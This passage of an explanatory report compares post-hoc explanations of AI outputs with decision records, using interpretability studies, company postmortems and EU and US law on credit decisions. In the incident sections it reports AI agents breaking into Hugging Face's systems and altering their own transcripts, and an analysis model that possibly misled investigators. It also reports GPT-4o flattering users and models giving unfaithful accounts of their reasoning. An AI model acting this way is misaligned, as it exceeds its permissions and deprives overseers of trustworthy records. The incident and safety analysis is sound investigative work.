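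Such a graph has to be checked by intervening in the original model. The graph for the Dallas sentence shows a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", as well as a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey's team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer with California's capital.

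A medical example is closer to the kind of decision people dispute. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked which other symptom to check for, and it suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. The patient's pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to these features. When the team suppressed the features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The team stresses that this was a textbook case and that doctors should not take it as a reason to trust such models unsupervised.

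### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example compares the computation with the model's own description of it. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. The graph shows two parallel calculations. One adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other finds only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

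When the team asked the model how it got the result, its answer described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens. The graph showed no such procedure, so the explanation was plausible but not faithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add in a different way.

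Interventions support part of this account. The same last-digit feature is active when the model predicts the year in an academic reference, because the year depends on adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. Replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the graph.

The example concerns a description the model gave after a one-word answer. It does not show that written steps have no effect when a model writes out a long sum, where each line becomes part of the input for the next. A different experiment addresses reasoning written before the answer. Lindsey's team asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model cannot compute that cosine internally. The graph shows it dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine, so that the result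 would be 4. When the team suggested other results, the written steps changed to fit them. On an easier problem with a square root, the model reached the right answer whatever the suggestion.

A hint experiment that examines only the model's outputs shows that the suggestion changed the answer. Here, the graph also shows where the suggestion entered the model's internal computation. But the team already had a good idea of what it would find, unlike an auditor looking for an unknown fault.

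### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms.

One cause is that the replacement model only approximates the original. On a small test model, without the corrections for a single prompt, the replacement picked the same next token as the original in half of the cases tested. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest cases. Error nodes compensate for the gap in an individual graph, but whatever passes through them stays unexplained.

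Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs also leave out how those patterns formed. The graph for the cosine problem shows how the suggested 4 shaped the working, but not why the model attended to the suggestion. In the mortgage case, "why did the assistant take her age into account?" may be the same kind of question. Later versions of the method also trace attention, though much about it remains unclear.

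These graphs also take a lot of work to analyse. Each one explains a single output token, so a 300-token answer would need 300 graphs unless someone decided which tokens matter. Even after software removes the minor parts, a graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then use their judgement to label and group these, so two analysts could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

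*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found a more basic fault in a toy model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of direct links that gave the same output. The penalty for using many features can encourage this, because a shorter route needs fewer of them. In the Dallas example, such an error would delete "Texas" from the graph. A missing step in a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it. The finding doesn't undermine the Texas step, which the graph showed and the intervention confirmed. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary.

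### SHAP on readable features

If features inside a model have readable names, a module could apply SHAP to them instead of to thousands of tokens, and report that "negative opinion" or "old age" contributed most. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, from October 2026, tested this idea on GPT-2 Small, using film reviews and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained simple classifiers to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and computed attributions for the features. They then changed features inside the language model and measured how this shifted the balance between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

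As the earlier comparison showed, the attributions predicted the size of these effects moderately well but barely predicted their direction. In the more complex classifier, SHAP and two gradient methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far better than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods was again weak evidence of faithfulness.

The team also edited sentences to create known causes. When they added a clause expressing an opinion, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the opinion, it did so only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Such a module would therefore be better at reporting what a text contains than at showing the effect of an omission, such as a customer's failure to mention her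 income.

Part of the mismatch may also arise because SHAP explained the classifiers, whereas the interventions changed the language model, and the two may use the same features differently. This choice was deliberate, because people want to know about the language model, but the results therefore reflect the whole setup and not SHAP alone. The test covers one small model and one task, and several of the weaker results changed with the sample of features.

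### Use in working modules

Attribution graphs are easier to make than they were in 2025. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes them, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to test the result. According to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of language models, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have replicated and extended the work.

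All of this is research, and there is no sign that explainability modules in everyday use compute attribution graphs or apply SHAP to internal features. The library works only for models that already have transcoders, and training them for a new model takes substantial resources. The bank could not use it on a model it reaches through a supplier's servers, because the method needs the model's learned values. Even with access, the bank would get a hypothesis about how the model produced one token, which it would have to test by intervening in the model's computation.

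Storing stated reasoning needs no such investment, and any organisation that receives the text can add it to its decision record. The record should label the reasoning as model output, like the answer, rather than as an explanation of the answer. An investigator can then use it to choose which facts to change in the prompt. If the assistant's reasoning emphasises the customer's wish for low monthly payments, the bank can remove that wish and rerun the prompt. The bank should also vary her age, even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

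## When a system goes wrong, do explanations or records locate the cause?

Changing the customer's age and rerunning the prompt works because somebody at the bank already suspects that her age affected the result. When a system starts to go wrong, engineers may not know what to test. One argument for explainability modules is that an engineer who reads enough explanations will notice the model relying on something it should ignore. Researchers have tested this by planting faults and seeing whether people find them. Developers have also published accounts of real faults, and explanations of single outputs play almost no part in those accounts.

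### Planted faults

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on cues unrelated to the task: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. One classifier estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. The team pasted the tag onto the X-rays of the pre-puberty group, so the network could identify that group by the tag instead of the bones. Other classifiers graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

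To confirm that a model relied on a cue, the team added the cue to images that the model had placed in some other class. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% moved, whichever cue they added. This direct test showed whether a model relied on the cue and needed no explanation method, but only someone who knows about the cue can run it.

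The team then compared attribution maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. For the dog pictures, the average structural similarity to the ideal map was as follows, where 1 means identical:

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
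| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag clearly when the model relied on it, and almost as clearly when it didn't. With plain gradients, the sound model's maps matched the tag more closely than the faulty model's. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays (0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model, 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one), but an engineer with only one model has no second set of maps to compare. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. The maps also can't reveal the tag if the engineer picks only untagged images.

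The team also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked them to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). A random group received a warning about possible misleading cues. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the training images with the most influence on the output, or scores from TCAV, a method in which a user supplies example images of a concept, such as a tag, and the software measures how sensitive the output is to it. The median ratings were:

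| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no kind of explanation led people to reject the faulty model conclusively. Every kind did lower the unwarned participants' median rating for that model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so these participants had become unsure without finding the fault, and the influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Only people who had the warning and saw TCAV scores leaned towards rejection. TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody supplies,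 so it too requires someone to suspect the cause first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But this claim is about the explanations themselves, and an engineer might not notice a difference that the measure detects.

Image explanations can expose a model's reliance on a hospital's markings, as the hand X-rays show. In the successful cases, the mark was visible and confined to one place, the engineer already suspected it, the image contained it, and she computed the map for the class associated with the mark. LIME's success with the newsgroup posts was similar, because "Posting" is a readable word that appeared in the posts being explained. A hospital that suspects its tags should therefore choose tagged images, look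 at the maps, then add or remove the tag and rerun the model. Without the rerun, it cannot tell real reliance from the false alarms in the first table.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors see a map in the middle of a diagnosis, when they have less time to study it than an engineer would. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI input, to measure each clinician's normal accuracy. Six came with a model's prediction, and Jabbour and colleagues randomly chose who would also see explanations.

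The clinicians worked at hospitals in 13 US states and took part between April 2022 and January 2023. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their number as 572, while MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* refers to data from more than 450.

Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% with an ordinary model but fell with the biased models, and explanations did not reverse the fall. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The evidence of the fault was on the screen, but the clinicians did not act on it. A highlighted patch of bone shows which part of the image the model used, but the clinician has to work out that the model was responding to density, and that low density is a sign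 of age, not pneumonia.

Both experiments are old, and neither tested a language model or a written explanation, but their results agree with other research on clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another of the eight, 118 people preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction. They were not experts, and satisfaction with an explanation does not show that it helps people catch errors.

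People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has affected them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs in 16 trials. Suggestions from an AI system strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding a simple list of important features did not increase that influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with whether the explanations changed what they prescribed. An organisation that evaluates its explainability module with a satisfaction survey will therefore learn little about how the module affects decisions.

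Some trials find a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports one, but the trial included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that only made people more likely to agree with the AI would improve accuracy in such a trial but reduce it when the advice was wrong. The result is therefore not evidence that explanations help people find faults.

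### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, Claude users began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults, none of them in the model's learned weights.

From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread its traffic greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The second fault was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to an English prompt might contain a Thai word. The third fault was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Anthropic had rewritten the code that picks each token and removed a workaround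 from December 2024, believing the underlying problem was solved. The workaround had been hiding a deeper error that sometimes made the system drop the most probable token.

Anthropic's usual tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic says users' reports of specific changes, their examples of odd behaviour, and patterns across different uses helped it isolate the faults. For the compiler fault, engineers also wrote a short program that reproduced the error.

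An explanation of a single reply could not have found any of these causes. If an explainability module removed parts of the prompt and reran the model to explain the Thai word, the result would depend on the server. The word would have almost no probability on a healthy server, so there would be nothing to explain, while on a faulty one the module would divide the word's probability among the English words of the prompt, which did not cause the error.

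Replaying failed requests would also have been an unreliable way to find the cause. When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a replayed request that was routed again would have reached a correct server more than 99 times out of 100. Anthropic writes that with the compiler fault, the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and that even turning on debugging tools could change the result. A decision record that names the server and its software would be more useful, because engineers could group the complaints by server and look for a server that appears too often.

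The strength of the evidence varies by model. Anthropic confirmed that the compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had user reports consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the change there as a precaution. If Sonnet 4's answers improved afterwards, that would show that something in the withdrawn change was responsible, but not which part.

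### An update with several changes

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a fault that arose in training. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update offline and with a small number of users, and the results looked good. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update. After two days of monitoring use and feedback, it added standing instructions to limit the damage and then restored the previous version.

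Going back to the old version showed that the update caused the fault, but not which part of the update was responsible. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI mainly suspects a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring responses. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so OpenAI believes the new signal weakened the main one, which had limited sycophancy.

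OpenAI cautiously describes this as an early assessment. To confirm it, the company would have to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and see whether the flattery disappeared. The post describes no such experiment. Removing the changes one at a time could also mislead if they caused sycophancy only in combination, because several might each turn out to be necessary.

A feature attribution for one flattering reply might have pointed to the user's request for encouragement. That would probably be correct but unhelpful, since the old version answered the same kind of request differently. The fault was a difference between the two versions across many conversations, and seeing it requires both versions or records of what both wrote.

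### Tracing goblins to a reward

A year later OpenAI published a more complete investigation. Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced it:

1. After complaints that the model was too familiar, they counted verbal tics in ChatGPT's responses. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%.
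2. When the habit grew with GPT-5.4, they broke the figures down by user setting. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins.
3. They took outputs that the model had produced during training and compared those that mentioned the creatures with others written for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.
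4. They followed the rate of mentions during training, both with and without the instructions for the Nerdy personality. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.
5. They searched the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many that contained the words.

The figures in the second step mean that a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could account for this difference. The third step points to the reward, and the fourth shows that the habit spread to conversations where neither the instructions nor the reward applied. OpenAI suggests that this happened partly because it reused the model's outputs as training examples, which taught later models the same habit.

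The evidence that the reward caused the goblin mentions is strong but incomplete. Responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in general, so the reward may have favoured playfulness, with goblins as a side effect. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and the post gives no results from a model retrained without the reward. Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but this is weaker evidence because the retirement also removed the personality's instructions.

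An explanation of one response would at best have identified part of the cause. For a Nerdy user, a feature attribution might have pointed to the instruction to be playful, but other users' prompts contained nothing that would explain the behavior. Training-data attribution might have picked out some of the fine-tuning examples, but not the reward that produced them, because the reward is not itself an example. The reward was found through a count over a very large number of responses, together with records of what the model had written in training and how each reward had scored it.

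### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and stated reasoning.

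The agents' stated reasoning was valuable here because it revealed a mistaken belief. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they wrote that an automatic grader would read their transcripts to check for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. A list of actions would have shown what the agents did about the grader, but not that their belief about it was mistaken. Stated reasoning is also likely to be more informative about such a long and complicated operation than about a single mortgage recommendation.

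Even this mass of material had gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but the investigators saw just one transcript from before 7 July. OpenAI told them it had erased the earlier messages when it switched to a fresh copy of the software the agents used as a message board. In its own report, OpenAI says it preserved the old copy's storage, so some of that history may still exist. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

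The agents had also altered about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so that in places the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small alterations, but acknowledges that a sufficiently successful one might leave no sign. Hash chains would not have caught these alterations. A log is better evidence when the system it describes cannot write to it.

Nobody could read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR says it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately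 misled the investigators. Readers outside OpenAI have even less evidence, because the company allowed the published report to quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word.

OpenAI responded slowly even though it had records of the agents' activity. According to its technical report, an internal team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the agents' tests and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert followed on 5 July. Incident-response leaders still did not understand what the messages between agents meant, and OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, a week after it ended. This supports Kroll's view that records support accountability only when somebody understands them.

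The investigation did not establish why the models were disposed to behave this way. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of the activity had been trained while an earlier message board was available, and one researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases. Either could have taught the agents to look for one another, but testing this was outside METR's remit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The goblin case suggests that such work would require outputs saved during training and the reward each one received.

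### Causes and evidence

| Cause | Case | Evidence that revealed it | Could an explanation of one output have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Hospital tag planted in training X-rays | Adding the tag to other images and rerunning the model | Only if someone already suspected the tag |
| Data | Creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples | A search of the examples | Training-data attribution might have found some |
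| Training | Reward that favoured creature words | Counts by user setting, reward scores, rates of mention during training | No, though it might have pointed to the Nerdy instructions |
| Training | Sycophantic update to GPT-4o | User feedback, then the list of changes (exact cause unconfirmed) | No |
| Configuration | Wrong setting on Anthropic's servers | Users' examples of strange output | No |
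| Infrastructure | Compiler fault at Anthropic | User reports and a short program that reproduced the error | No |
| Input | Impossible tasks given to OpenAI's agents | Transcripts and stated reasoning | Partly, from the stated reasoning |

Apart from the planted tag, these cases are a selected sample, because the companies decided what to publish and a company that never finds the cause of a fault has little to write about. Anthropic says that it does not usually share this much technical detail. METR's investigators took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they admit that in some drafting and redaction decisions they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. The table can therefore show which kinds of evidence have been used to find which kinds of cause, but not how often they succeed.

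The sample also favours records over explanations. All the real incidents come from two developers of large language models, for which feature attribution takes a lot of compute and is hard to interpret. A lender whose model has fifty inputs can compute attributions easily, and if someone had accidentally included the application's reference number among the inputs, a list of top features might reveal it within minutes. Lenders rarely publish such discoveries. The developers may also have tried explanation methods and not reported them because they didn't help or played only a small part.

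## What does the law require, and can a post-hoc explanation supply it?

The law may require a lender to give explanations whether or not they help engineers find faults. It may also require the lender to keep records, and people easily confuse the two duties because legislators often put both under the heading of transparency. A chart of Shapley values computed months after a refusal cannot replace a log the lender was required to keep, and a log entry such as "0.80, refused" does not give the applicant a reason.

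### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for high-risk systems. Annex III, one list of these systems, includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, so it covers the lender's model. It is less clear whether it covers the bank's mortgage assistant, because recommending a product may not be the same as assessing a customer. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, published in April 2026, mentions an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions, but adds that it would be hard to claim for an agent that calls tools and acts on the results.

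The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, from deployers, who use it. A lender that builds and runs its own model is both.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The stated aim is a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

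The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. These must log the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act lists no fields for the loan model, so a lender might log the time, model version and score of every run, but not the income and debt the model received, and argue that this serves all three purposes. Settling one applicant's dispute is not among those purposes, so a record detailed enough to replay a decision may go beyond what Article 12 requires.

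Article 12 also does not require logs to be tamper-proof. It is reasonable to worry that a log's owner could alter it unnoticed, and a hash chain with hashes deposited with an outside party would address much of that worry. A Help Net Security contributor, who is developing a tool that signs logs, argues that a log that could have been altered this way has zero value as evidence. This is too strong, because the applicant's own papers or a successful replay could corroborate the log.

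*Article 19* (activeMind.legal, a law firm's copy) requires providers to keep automatic logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", and *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk, the official text) requires the same of deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the refused applicant complains after eight months, the lender may already have deleted the log. Whether it was entitled to do so depends on whether six months was long enough for a credit model. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with their other regulatory documents, so for many lenders the period will depend on financial services law.

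The words about control in Article 26 matter to the bank because its supplier may hold some of the logs, and the article does not oblige the bank to keep logs it has never had. Even a company that controls its logs may be unable to produce them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover a particular AI system and that somebody knows how to retrieve its logs.

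A post-hoc explanation cannot meet any of these duties, since it is not a record of what happened when the system ran.

Technical standards should eventually make Article 12 more specific. The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight, and the draft international standard ISO/IEC DIS 24970 covers the logging of AI systems. Neither was complete in April 2026, according to Help Net Security. Until they are, a lender has to use the three purposes to decide which fields to log.

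### Explanations for deployers and for applicants

Article 13 covers what a provider, such as a software company selling a credit model, must give a deployer, such as the lender that buys it. The official text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 13*) requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output", and how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

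A post-hoc module can supply part of this. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as directly providing the information that explains an output. But the instructions must also be complete and correct. Even with correctly computed SHAP charts, a provider would have trouble meeting that standard if it didn't name the baseline, or if it described the charts as showing which change would have reversed a refusal.

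Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13(3)(b)(ii) requires providers to disclose the instability of SHAP rankings. Point (ii) covers circumstances that affect the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but a model's scores can be accurate even if its explanations change with every retraining. The wording they cite about risks to fundamental rights comes from point (iii). Their argument is stronger there, because a lender that takes its reasons from an unstable ranking may lead applicants to contest the wrong thing.

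Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of nearly any system in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, she can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken".

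A short letter could do this for the loan. It would state that a model scored her application at 0.80, that the lender refuses scores of 0.50 or above, that her low income and high debt together produced the score, and whether a member of staff reviewed it. The score, the threshold and whether staff reviewed it all come from the decision record. Only the reason for the score requires an explanation of the model, and the lender can read that from the table. For a model with fifty inputs, a post-hoc method might suggest the main elements, but the lender would have to check them by rerunning the model.

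*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further and argues that Article 86 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article does not mention challenges, but a recital, part of the Act's introductory reasoning, supports BEUC by stating that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. On that reading, a letter that cites high debt but omits the recorded amount would be a poor explanation, because the applicant could not tell if a clerk had entered it wrongly.

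### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, including credit models, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union said it postponed the duties because standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

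The Omnibus did not change the wording of these four articles or of Article 86, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, by a law firm, confirms that the substance of Annex III is unchanged too. Several provisions around them did change:

- Breaches of the duty to make a written agreement on information and technical access can now lead to fines. The duty applies to the provider of a high-risk system and to anyone who supplies a model or component for it, so it could help a provider obtain records from its supplier.
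- By August 2027 the Commission must specify where sector laws already protect people well enough to limit duties such as those in Articles 12, 13 and 19. This applies only to AI in regulated products.
- Machinery leaves the Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so a retention period for Temel's warehouse robots may come from there.

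If a private lender put its model into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the model's design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear from the text whether routine retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design. If it does not, a lender could retrain an old model for years without the duties applying, even if retraining changed the model's explanations.

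For a model already in use, Article 86 seems to apply only from December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. The exemption for older systems also supports the later date, since it covers the whole regulation and not just the postponed chapter. A court could decide otherwise. On a literal reading the applicant can already use Article 86, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties and the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026.

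### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an applicant in the EU a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect her. The Court of Justice interpreted those words on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her, by an automated assessment, not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

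The Court held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

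That suggestion resembles the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues. The lender could write: "With an adequate income, or with low debt, we would have accepted your application." A post-hoc search can find such statements, and rerunning the model with the changed inputs can confirm them. The words "actually applied" mean that the search must run on the model version that scored her. Meeting a duty to explain therefore depends in practice on records, even where the law does not specify which ones to keep.

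Feature attributions fit the ruling less well. A chart of Shapley values is concise and easy to read but, as the earlier calculation showed, does not give the effect of changing one fact.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court held that national law cannot decide the outcome in advance. The lender must therefore be able to produce its model's workings for an authority even if the applicant never sees them.

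Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc wrote that the added value of Article 86 was questionable if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation, but that it could still be useful. The ruling has since confirmed that the GDPR contains such a right for fully automated decisions. Article 86 should therefore matter most when a person makes the decision based on a model's output, for example when a loan officer considers the 0.80 and refuses the loan.

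### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

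Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the US duty is narrower than the European one. A notice reading "income insufficient; excessive obligations" could satisfy the US duty without explaining how the two factors combined.

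In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued a circular stating that a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in force before relying on it. Circulars set out how an agency reads the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it remains even if a circular is withdrawn.

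"High debt" could be a lawful principal reason for refusing the applicant even if another defensible baseline puts income first, because the commentary allows more than one way of choosing reasons for a refusal based on a score. It describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's result on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

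These methods suit traditional scorecards, which assign separate points to each factor. The loan model has no separate points for income and debt, so the lender would have to adapt the methods, for instance by using the comparison groups as baselines for Shapley values. The accepted applicants closest to the cut-off have an adequate income and high debt, and score 0.40. All applicants, represented by the population used earlier, score 0.44 on average.

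| Comparison group | Low income | High debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| All applicants | 0.155 | 0.205 | 0.36 |

With the first group, low income is the only reason, because the people in it also have high debt. With the second, high debt is the larger reason. Both groups have official backing, and both calculations correctly describe the same model.

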